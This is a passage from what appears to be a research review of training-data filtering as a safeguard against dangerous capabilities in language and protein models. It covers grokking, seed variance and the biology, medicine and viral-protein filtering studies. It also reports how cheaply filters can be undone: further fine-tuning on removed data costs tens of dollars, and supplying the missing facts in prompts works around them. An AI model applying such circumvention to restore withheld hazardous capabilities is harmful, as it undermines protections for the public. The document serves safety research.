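Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the same dependence on ηλ for linear models and shows that the weights drift in directions that leave every training prediction unchanged, so the training loss does not indicate that grokking is approaching. Grokking does not require features to change. Pracher and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that it can occur in ridge regression, the method used in the two-part example.

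When Truong and colleagues trained ten networks at each strength of weight decay, the results were as follows.

| λ | Networks that generalized |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.1 to 1.0 | 10 of 10, after 12,700 steps at the weak end and 2,100 at the strong end |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 |

The two failures probably have different causes. Very strong decay stops a network from reaching weights that fit the data at all. With very weak decay, the formula predicts a delay of around 100,000 steps, so those networks may have just needed more time. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) supports the second explanation. Holding the weights above the size at which networks usually generalize delayed generalization but did not prevent it, and networks that seemed unable to generalize had run out of training steps. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026) gives the same explanation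 for failures at its weakest setting, where training ended after 15,000 passes through the data.

The amount of data also affects the delay. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), which analyses 297 runs that did generalize, the time to generalization was roughly proportional to

(data fraction)<sup>−2.04</sup> × λ<sup>−0.64</sup>

for a given network size and learning rate. Doubling the share of possible sums in the training data therefore makes generalization come about four times sooner, while doubling the weight decay makes it come about 1.6 times sooner. Combined with a fixed stopping point, this smooth relationship can produce a sharp threshold. Suppose a network generalizes at step 11,000 and its developer stops at step 10,000. With a tenth more data, it would generalize at about step 9,100, and the final test would show near-perfect accuracy instead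 of failure.

Someone with the network could get the same result by training it for another thousand steps on only the permitted data. It is unclear whether this could happen with a filtered language model, because grokking experiments repeat a small dataset thousands of times, whereas language models are usually trained on most of their pre-training text only a few times.

### Starting weights

A network's weights start as random numbers, whose typical size is called the initialization scale. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* that this scale can determine whether a transformer composes or memorizes. Their task applied two operations in a row to a number, with each operation chosen from adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. Of the 16 ordered pairs, 14 had correct answers in the training data.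 For subtracting 2 and then 8, the training answers were deliberately wrong, subtracting a total of 6 instead of 10. The reverse order, subtracting 8 and then 2, was held out of training.

Transformers with small starting weights correctly subtracted 10 on the held-out pair. Those with larger starting weights subtracted 6, copying the wrong answer from the mirror-image pair. With very large starting weights, deep transformers failed even on new numbers for pairs they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small weights must grow to fit the data, and that learning four operations takes less growth than learning each pair separately or memorizing every example. For each type of answer, they reported the best result from nine learning rates, so the experiment shows what such transformers can learn but not how often they learn it.

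The same group extended this work in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025). In one test, transformers learned to add numbers from 0 to 999 using training data that omitted every sum in which both numbers were between 400 and 600. They generally got the omitted sums right with small starting weights or strong weight decay, but not with large starting weights or weak decay. Another test used an image generator trained on four of the eight combinations of two colours, two shapes and two sizes. When asked for a small red circle, it drew a triangle. Earlier researchers had found that this failure persisted after fine-tuning, but it disappeared when the group trained the generator from smaller starting weights. A limit that persists after fine-tuning can therefore still depend on a setting unrelated to the data.

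Smaller starting weights are not always better, though. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained small transformers to apply two of eight random rearrangements of 16 symbols in sequence, holding out 19 of the 64 ordered pairs. With larger starting weights, the models learned to compose with all 12 seeds. With the smallest weights tested, 8 of 12 did, and the other four got only 18 to 27 percent of the held-out cases right. Ali's theory predicts that composition develops more slowly from small weights but still well within the length of training, so Ali attributes the four failures to unlucky draws of the starting weights. The tasks also differ, since random rearrangements lack the numerical pattern that additions follow.

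Timing mattered even more in Ali's experiments. Without weight decay, accuracy on held-out pairs was about 15 percent. Applying weight decay only during the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps made no difference, but applying it only from step 5,000 to step 10,000 raised accuracy to 93 percent, slightly more than the 91 percent with weight decay throughout. Starting the early period 100 steps later raised average accuracy from 15 to 61 percent, and starting it 400 steps later raised it to 93 percent. Ali's explanation is that weight decay can favour composition only after memorization has grown enough for the two to respond differently to it.

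Each of these averages covers only three or four seeds, and constant weight decay gave 91 percent in one experiment but 77 percent in another with apparently the same settings. The effect did not appear in other tasks. In modular addition, constant weight decay worked about five times faster than decay limited to part of training. On SCAN's held-out "jump" commands, none of the schedules worked.

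### The same data with a different seed

The clearest evidence that chance alone can change what a model learns comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On new examples similar to the training data, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

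The researchers then gave the models sentences with subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will answer that it does. The models' accuracy on these cases ranged from 0 to 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A developer who trained only one model could have concluded that models learn nothing about word order from this data, or that they learn a fair amount.

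Runs that generalize differently may also be hard to turn into one another. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research on the same 100 models found that those that use grammar and those that match words lie in different basins, which are regions of low loss separated by areas of higher loss.

McCoy and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with similar results on artificial tasks. In one, Liška and others trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine look-up tables. Most failed on new combinations, but a few succeeded. If the researchers had trained only ten networks, they could easily have missed the successes.

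Random variation can also make progress look more sudden than it is. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), transformers that learned addition fell into two groups at many sizes, one that handled longer numbers well and one that did not. If a developer trains one model of each size, accuracy will appear to jump whenever the next model happens to be in the better group.

### Data mixtures that make the outcome unstable

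How much the random seed matters depends on the training data. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using 50 seeds for each dataset. The training questions fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

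The rule that the transformers learned depended on a second task, in which they only copied statements. Some statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn example, and others had all their clauses at the end. When they copied only the second kind, none of the 50 transformers learned the correct rule, but most did when they copied only the first kind. All the transformers scored perfectly on questions like those in training. A filter that examined only the questions would have missed the statements that affected which rule the transformers learned.

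Mixing the statements made the outcome unpredictable. When 10 percent of the statements had their clauses at the end, some transformers learned the correct rule and got every unseen case right, some learned the wrong rule and got every one wrong, and others never settled on either. In this last group, accuracy on the unseen cases rose and fell during training, although scores on familiar questions stayed perfect. If the 10 percent refers to the statements alone, it was about 5 percent of the whole training set. When only 1 percent of the statements were the helpful kind, transformers still reliably learned the wrong rule, so that small an amount did not remove the limit.

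Varying the sentence structures had a similar effect. Qin and colleagues kept the number of helpful statements at 50,000 but changed how many structures they contained. With fewer than five structures, the transformers memorized them and could not apply the rule to new ones. With 5 to 20, the results were unstable, and with 50 or more, the transformers reliably learned the correct rule. Near a threshold, then, a small change in the data may change the odds of each outcome more than it changes any one model's score.

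### Why noise helps in some experiments and hurts in others

| Intervention | Task | Effect on unseen cases | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise words in training prompts | Longer SCAN-style commands | Slightly worse | An and Du |
| More layers | Longer SCAN-style commands | Almost none | An and Du |
| Activity-dependent noise, or the matching penalty | Four separate functions | Modules form, composition not tested | Qian and colleagues |
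| Separate channels from the start | Functions with regions withheld | Much better in most runs | Qian and colleagues |
| Stronger weight decay | Modular arithmetic | Success comes sooner, but fails if decay is too strong | Truong and colleagues |
| Smaller starting weights | Pairs of additions and subtractions | Better | Zhang and colleagues |
| Smaller starting weights | Pairs of random rearrangements | Less reliable | Ali |
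| Weight decay 400 steps later | Pairs of random rearrangements | From 15 to 93 percent | Ali |
| New seed only | Sentences with subject and object swapped | From 0 to 66 percent | McCoy and colleagues |
| Mixed sentence types | Forming questions | All right, all wrong or unstable, depending on the seed | Qin and colleagues |

The effect of noise seems to depend on which solution it makes harder to learn. Random words in a prompt can separate a modifier from its action, which obscures the pattern the network needs to learn. This fits An and Du's finding that the error rose for modifiers but not for connectors. Noise in the hidden units leaves the examples intact but makes solutions that mix unrelated inputs harder to learn. Weight decay helps similarly when memorizing the examples takes larger weights than learning the rule. In the two-part example, the features were fixed, so the ridge penalty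 could not lead to better features and only pulled the prediction away from the correct value.

Wrong training answers can do more damage because a network may apply them to new cases, though in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, whether it did depended on the starting weights. Mistakes by a classifier that filters a corpus differ from wrong answers because they change which examples the model sees. Developers commonly use weight decay and dropout for reasons unrelated to safety, but these experiments suggest that they could also help a model reach a combination the developer tried to exclude.

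### What one failed run can show

Suppose a developer trains a model on filtered data and finds that it lacks the excluded ability. If the same procedure would produce the ability in a fraction q of runs, a single run will miss it with probability 1 − q. More generally, if n runs with different seeds all fail, the data are still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with any q up to

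1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

If no runs succeed, the upper bound on the true success rate, at 95 percent confidence, is 95 percent for one run, 26 percent for ten and 6 percent for fifty. Even Truong and colleagues' result of 0 out of 10 is therefore consistent with a success rate of about a quarter.

The formula also applies only if nothing changes between runs except the seed. It therefore doesn't cover a developer who tests filters on short trial runs and then trains the final model for longer or with different weight decay. The grokking results show how an ability missing from every trial run could appear in the final one.

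A developer can still get good evidence about the model it will release by testing that model thoroughly. If the model fails, the test is much weaker evidence that the filtered data caused the failure, or that the next model trained on the same data will fail too. In Qin and colleagues' unstable runs, even a single model's result depended on when training stopped, because accuracy on unseen cases could change sharply between checkpoints while accuracy on familiar cases stayed at 100 percent.

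## Experiments that filter the training data of language and protein models

Qin and colleagues could train 50 transformers on each dataset because their transformers were small. Filtering experiments with real text and real exams are far more expensive, so researchers usually compare only one or a few filtered models with an unfiltered one.

### A filter for dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues tried to produce models that lack knowledge useful for biological weapons. Their fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge was the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public test with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer material.

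The first stage of the filter searched for documents containing two or more of 6,178 technical terms. On labelled documents, this search caught 98 percent of the relevant ones, but only 44 to 58 percent of the documents it caught were relevant. The "strong" filter removed every document the search caught, which was 8.4 percent of the web text and 9.4 percent of the later material. The "weak" filter treated the web text the same way, but in the later material it removed only the documents that a trained classifier also flagged, which reduced the share removed to 5.0 percent. Filtering increased training compute by less than 1 percent.

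Multiple-choice questions turned out to be a poor measure of ignorance, because a model can beat random guessing without knowing the subject. Random guessing scores 25 percent on WMDP-Bio, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. Three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the answer options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions. They also used a second version of the test, which never shows the model the options side by side. The model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length. The last column of the table shows scores on MMLU, a general test that covers 57 subjects.

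| Training data | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Options scored separately (1,076 questions) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were scored separately. On multiple choice, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that much of this remaining lead is skill at multiple-choice tests, not knowledge of biology. Consistent with this, an attack that manipulated the models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores but not their scores when the options were scored separately. The filtered models' low scores do not seem to come from a lack of practice with the format, because further training on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents, screened with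 the same list of terms, raised the scores of both the filtered and the unfiltered model by about two points.

Two other combinations of the filters gave similar results, between 35 and 37 percent on multiple choice and between 25 and 26 percent on the other version, which makes it less likely that the main result is an accident of one training run. However, even the unfiltered model had only begun to acquire the ability that the filter prevented. It scored around 50 percent on the full test when O'Brien and colleagues stopped training, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 64.6 percent on the same 868 questions.

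In an experiment at the AI developer Anthropic, Chen and colleagues filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. They reported that this preserved useful abilities and reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent, measured relative to random guessing. In absolute terms, accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. If guessing scores 25 percent, the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and the filter removed a third of that margin.

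### Removing tokens instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and still misses short passages of the targeted material. Rathi and Radford measured both problems when they filtered out medicine while trying to preserve biology. In the documents their document classifier flagged as medical, only half of the tokens were medical. Only about 23 percent of all documents contained no medical tokens, so many documents that passed the filter still contained some medicine.

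Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents because there is no large collection of labelled tokens to learn from. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features people can describe in words. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. Running this on a whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.89 on web text.

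They then trained models with 521 million parameters on data after the filters had removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. Among models that performed equally well on medical text, those trained with token filtering did better on biology than those trained with document filtering. A developer can therefore use token filtering to reduce a model's medical ability by the same amount while losing less of its ability in related subjects.

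After either kind of filtering, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects. On health questions that people commonly search for, a separate language model judged the answers after token filtering to be 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's answers. One filtered model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and another described a cold as "characterized by a lack of heat".

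Fluent nonsense about medicine could also be harmful, so a developer might want the model to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model whose training data had medical tokens replaced with a placeholder refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

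Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy to learn after token filtering because the model only has to distinguish familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar ones. In line with this, small models trained with token filtering could tell medical from non-medical text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out two subjects might therefore struggle to train a different response to each.

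### Nested filters for viral proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, so researchers can write it as a string of letters and train a language model to fill in hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. They used four nested filters on the training data, each removing everything that the narrower ones did.

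| What the filter removed | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote (such as animals and plants) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and proteins closely related to theirs | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

The tests measured three things. The first was the models' average loss when filling in hidden amino acids. The second was how well the models ranked the effects of mutations, measured by correlation with rankings from laboratory experiments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The third was how well a simple classifier could use the models' internal activity to predict which distant parts of the amino acid chain touch when the protein folds.

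At 3 billion parameters, the model trained without viral data did worse than the unfiltered model on viral proteins in all three tests. Its average correlation was 0.124 lower across 31 experiments on viral proteins but almost unchanged across 186 experiments on other proteins. Its contact prediction was 2.8 percentage points worse for viral proteins and 0.6 points better for other proteins.

Most of this damage was in one family, the retroviruses. They accounted for about 77.5 percent of the increase in loss among families with enough test sequences. They were also the only family with a statistically clear decline on mutations. Their correlation fell by 0.342, while two other families, with nine and five experiments, hardly changed. Retroviruses probably declined most because the unfiltered models were much better at them than at any other family, so they had more ability to lose. The average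 over all viruses is therefore a poor guide to the effect on any particular one.

The number of sequences a filter removes is also a poor guide to how much it harms the model. In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.161 and the narrowest by 0.102. Switching from the widest filter to the narrowest would restore about 98 percent of the removed sequences but undo only 37 percent of the increase in loss. The narrower filters mostly affected the families they removed, and training on many other viruses did not make a model good at the missing ones.

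### How the effect grows with model size

Rathi and Radford estimated the compute slowdown from filtering, which is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold when they filtered out documents and more than 7,000-fold when they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

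Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a 7,000-fold slowdown makes the model much less than 7,000 times worse. If loss is proportional to C<sup>−0.05</sup>, where C is the compute, dividing the compute by 30 raises the loss by 19 percent, and dividing it by 7,000 raises the loss by 56 percent.

The figure of 7,000 also seems to be an extrapolation. Rathi and Radford increased training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the size. Their smallest model, with 61 million parameters, would have used about 1/900 of the compute of the largest. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the compute would be smaller than any in the comparison, so its loss must have been estimated by extending the trend line. The advantage of token filtering is therefore more certain than its exact size.

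The slowdown also depends on when filtering starts. In models with up to 521 million parameters, leaving the first 40 percent of training unfiltered made the filter about ten times less effective. So a developer who filters only the last stage of training would lose most of the benefit.

The effect of filtering also grew with size in the protein models. Maiwald and colleagues found that from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without viruses. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Maiwald and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Roland and others, which reported the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

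The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size because unfiltered models improve faster, not because filtered models get worse. The largest protein model trained without viruses was better at viral mutations than the smallest unfiltered one. A developer therefore can't assume that a growing gap will keep a filtered model's dangerous abilities low in absolute terms.

The trend might also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently large model could learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that a filter misses. The largest model in these three studies had 6.9 billion parameters, so the studies do not show whether this happens in larger models.

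### What further training restores

To find out whether an adversary could undo their filter, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on 24,453 scientific papers about the excluded subject, including papers behind the test questions. The longest runs had 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens. Their blog post reports that the filtered models improved but were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model at the end. The 305 million tokens are therefore a lower bound on the amount of this kind of training needed to recover the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues later overstated the recovery by describing 305 million tokens as the amount needed.

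O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pre-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when the model processes harmful text. Before any attack, circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did. But a small amount of further training on the biology papers brought the circuit-broken model's scores back to the level of the unprotected model. Even training on Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model for an innocent purpose could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident.

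O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by training the models on papers that another language model had rewritten to contain false information about the excluded subject. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' test scores. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary of biology to guess better. If so, text can raise a model's score on an excluded subject even if it contains no correct facts about that subject.

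Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on text from the domain to be forgotten. They trained each model on medical text until its loss matched that of the unfiltered model. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU. Token filtering required 3 times as many as RMU if the medical tokens had stayed in the model's input during pre-training, and 13 times as many if a placeholder had replaced them.

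In this comparison, document filtering of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used was only slightly more durable than unlearning, whereas they found it more than ten times as durable as earlier safeguards. The difference may come from how each study measured durability. A model can reduce its loss on medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, which would not help it much with exam questions about particular facts.

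The filtered protein models recovered almost completely. In the most expensive case, the 3-billion-parameter model needed between 14 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 24 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations to match the unfiltered model at filling in hidden amino acids. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost at $47 to $79, assuming $4 an hour for an H100, a common AI chip. Recovering the ability to predict the effects of mutations took less than half as many operations. Recovery also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

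| Study | Further training | Share of pre-training tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens | 0.06% | Improved, but still below the unfiltered model |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | 0.25 to 0.42% | Matched the unfiltered model |

To recover fully, the protein model needed at least four times as much further training, as a share of pre-training tokens, as O'Brien and colleagues gave their models. Those models might also have recovered fully with that much training, although it would have repeated the same papers many times.

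#### Whether larger models need a larger share

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share and noted the disagreement. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens, since they learn more from each step. But the larger models also had a larger gap to close, and this outweighed their faster learning.

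The results may disagree partly because the teams trained their models differently. Maiwald and colleagues used the same number of pre-training tokens for every model size, so recovery tokens can rise as a share of pre-training tokens only if their number rises. Rathi and Radford's largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as their smallest, so even if its recovery took ten times as many tokens, the share would have fallen by two thirds. Both results are therefore compatible with larger models needing more tokens to recover, though the effect of model size may also differ between text and proteins.

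The protein results are also less clear at the largest size. The reported compute corresponds to about 1,000 to 1,500 steps of further training for the model with 150 million parameters, 3,500 to 4,000 for 650 million, and 3,000 to 5,000 for 3 billion. The last two ranges overlap, so the number of tokens may have stopped growing with model size. Each combination of size and filter had only one training run, which adds to the uncertainty. The cost still rose because each token takes more compute in a larger model.

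### Durable compared with other safeguards, but cheap to attack

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100. One of the long training runs took close to ten hours on an H200, a newer chip, or about $50 at $5 an hour. That run did not fully reverse the filter's effect, so a complete reversal would cost more, but even ten such runs would cost only about $500. The estimate assumes that suitable training data are available, and they add that some adversaries may not know how to fine-tune a language model. By comparison, pre-training each model took about 15,600 chip-hours, and the computing contract for all of the project's pre-training was worth $476,000.

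"Durable" and "cheap" are therefore both fair descriptions. Filtering withstood much more additional training than the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues compared it with, but those safeguards set a low standard. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost.

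O'Brien and colleagues base their case for filtering on the scarcity of good training data. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. From this, they infer that an adversary might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, and get considerable expert help, to assemble good training material. Material on real weapons could be even harder to obtain. However, they do not know how good the data would have to be, and their experiment does not settle this because it used only one expert-curated collection.

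Obtaining the removed data is hardly an obstacle for viral proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of finding data out of their estimate, and they conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. The cost of recovering a filtered capability thus depends less on the price of computing than on whether an adversary can obtain the removed data.

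Computing costs could become a larger obstacle as models grow. The recovery cost of the protein models rose three- to sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If it kept rising in proportion to model size, a model a hundred times larger than the biggest one would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000 to restore. That might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. The projection is weak, however, because it is based on only two model sizes.

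*Deep Ignorance*'s first author, Kyle O'Brien, worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He writes that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models. He expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

An adversary may be able to get around filtering without changing the weights, by supplying the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers about the excluded subject. The filtered models did little better than guessing when given only the questions, but came close to the unfiltered model when each prompt also included the abstract.

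Circuit breaking was more effective here because it disrupts a model's processing of the subject even when the prompt contains the facts. Adding it to a filtered model also improved resistance to several other attacks. But none of the defences tested, alone or combined, withstood an adversary who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

How much this matters depends on what the adversary already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find dangerous information for the model, a person could use the same tool without it. That argument is strongest when the information is easy to understand. A filtered model could still help someone who has found a technical paper but can't follow it, and the experiment suggests that filtering does little to prevent this.

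The same weakness could be useful if people can use the model only through the developer's service. The developer could keep dual-use knowledge out of the weights and let only trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. Rathi and Radford propose a related arrangement, with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for approved users. A developer could make the fully capable model by training the filtered one further on the excluded text.

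Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering could also be less effective for protein models that look up related sequences while running. They did not test any such model, so their results on how hard it is to recover filtered capabilities apply only to an adversary who changes the weights.

### Facts or composed skills

The tests in these studies mostly measure factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues describe WMDP-Bio as such a test and note that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as using software tools over many steps. When they supplied the missing facts in the prompt, the filtered models could use them. The models had kept their general skills of reading and drawing conclusions, which is desirable because those skills also make them useful.

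The filters, too, select text by its subject. Rathi and Radford explain that their classifier detects medical knowledge, while the ideal filter would remove whatever improves medical ability. Their classifier would miss any text that improves that ability without looking medical.

All three studies removed an entire subject, including both its facts and the examples of how to use them. Ramesh and colleagues, who worked with symbol strings, instead kept every part in the training data and withheld only certain combinations. The near-chance exam scores are therefore good evidence that a model can't reconstruct the facts of a missing subject, but they provide little evidence about whether it could combine permitted skills into a forbidden one.

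The protein models provide the closest evidence. Maiwald and colleagues took the largest model trained with the widest filter and trained it further on laboratory measurements of mutations in only non-viral proteins. Its correlation on held-out viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of 16 viral experiments, the same training closed 33 percent of the gap.

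The unfiltered model gained even more from this training and remained 0.091 ahead on the first set. It thus seems that a model can learn the general part of predicting mutations' effects from permitted proteins, and that the filter withheld only the part that depends on having seen viruses.

Filtering is probably weakest where an ability requires little special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The model was only slightly harder than an unfiltered one to train further to comply with harmful requests, and examples of harmful answers in the prompt influenced it more.

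Dangerous scientific abilities may lie between such behaviour and pure recall. In a post about GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to dual-use abilities, Anthropic cautions that some of these abilities might be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method, including data filtering, to separate them cleanly.

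## Evidence on filter errors and indirect learning

The filters in the language-model experiments all let some excluded material through, and the models still did badly on the excluded subject. The experiments do not show how much more could have got through before the ability returned, or what a model can learn from text that no filter would flag, such as scattered observations that together imply a fact.

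### Random errors in the labels

Even the best classifier that Rathi and Radford trained to find medical tokens disagreed with their reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens. To find out how much further errors would matter, they flipped some of its decisions at random, so that medical tokens stayed in and harmless ones dropped out. At each level of noise they trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters. If the classifier is right with probability a and each decision flips with probability r, the error rate is

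1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

With a = 0.89, flipping 5 percent of the decisions raises the error rate from 11 to 14.9 percent, and flipping 10 percent raises it to 18.8 percent.

The compute slowdown on medical text fell as a power law as the filter's error rate rose, so a small increase in errors weakened the filter much more when the error rate was low than when it was already high. Suppose, for illustration, that the slowdown is proportional to (error rate)<sup>−3</sup>. Raising the error rate from 11 to 15 percent would then remove 61 percent of the slowdown, while raising it from 41 to 45 percent would remove only 24 percent.

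In the introduction's terms, the response is smooth but steep. If a fifth of the corpus is medical, flipping 5 percent of the filter's decisions returns medical tokens amounting to a little under 1 percent of the corpus. That is small compared with what the filter removes, but it noticeably weakens the limit, without a sudden jump.

The figure of 11 percent is uncertain. The reference labels came from the sparse autoencoder and contain mistakes, so the classifier may be right in some of the cases counted as errors. Random flips also differ from real errors, which tend to cluster around particular words and topics. Random flips may do more harm than the same number of clustered errors, because they expose the model to a little of every medical topic, and Lake and Baroni found that variety helped their networks more than repetition.

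A second experiment avoids this problem by using real errors. Rathi and Radford filtered the corpus with six classifiers whose F1 scores on web text ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and set each to remove exactly 20 percent of all tokens. Classifiers with higher F1 scores filtered better, which supports the conclusion that accuracy matters even among fairly good classifiers.

### How filtering can be both sensitive to noise and robust to it

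The same paper describes filtering as robust to noisy labels when there is enough pre-training compute. This need not contradict the noise experiment, which started from a threshold that balances recall against precision. The robustness claim applies to a much stricter threshold, at which the filter removes anything that looks even slightly medical.

Suppose a corpus of a million tokens contains 200,000 medical ones. A balanced filter that classifies 89 percent of each kind correctly leaves 22,000 medical tokens and 712,000 others. A strict filter that removes 99 percent of the medical tokens and 60 percent of the rest leaves 2,000 medical tokens and 320,000 others. The strict filter therefore leaves one eleventh as much medical text as the balanced one, and a little under half as much other text. Rathi and Radford expect that a large enough model can still learn the permitted subjects from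 what is left, because larger models need fewer examples.

They tested this by training models of up to 521 million parameters at a range of filter thresholds. As the models grew, stricter filters came closer to the ideal of poor performance on medicine and good performance elsewhere. Stricter filters also made the models worse at everything, so a developer would have to use more compute to get the same general ability.

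However, the test used their best classifier, so the claim that a bad one would also work is only an inference. A stricter threshold can correct errors only on tokens the classifier was unsure about. If 5 percent of the strict filter's decisions in the example were later flipped at random, nearly 10,000 medical tokens would return to the corpus, and no threshold could prevent it.

The results are more encouraging for noise in the labels used to train the classifier. Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole documents or sentences, gave every token the label of the passage it came from, and trained token classifiers on these crude labels. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than the original, although the gap grew with model size. In another test, a small classifier labelled the training data for a larger one. The larger classifier was more accurate than the small one when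 both classified tokens, but less accurate when both classified documents. A developer can therefore start from rough labels if the filter works on tokens, as long as its final decisions are accurate.

### French learned from English pages

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, could translate some French even though its developers had removed non-English pages from its training data. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in some 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000. Rathi and Radford note that the French came in short sequences inside English documents, as when an English speaker quotes "Je ne suis pas un imbecile".

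GPT-2 translated poorly between French and English, though. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 11.5 when translating French into English, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. It scored 5 when translating English into French, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution.

The difference between the two translation directions suggests that permitted text supplied much of the ability. GPT-2 was very good at English, so a rough idea of what the French words meant was enough to produce a passable English sentence, but it had no such advantage when writing French. Because many French words resemble English ones, it is hard to tell how much the 10 megabytes of French contributed without comparing GPT-2 to a version trained on no French.

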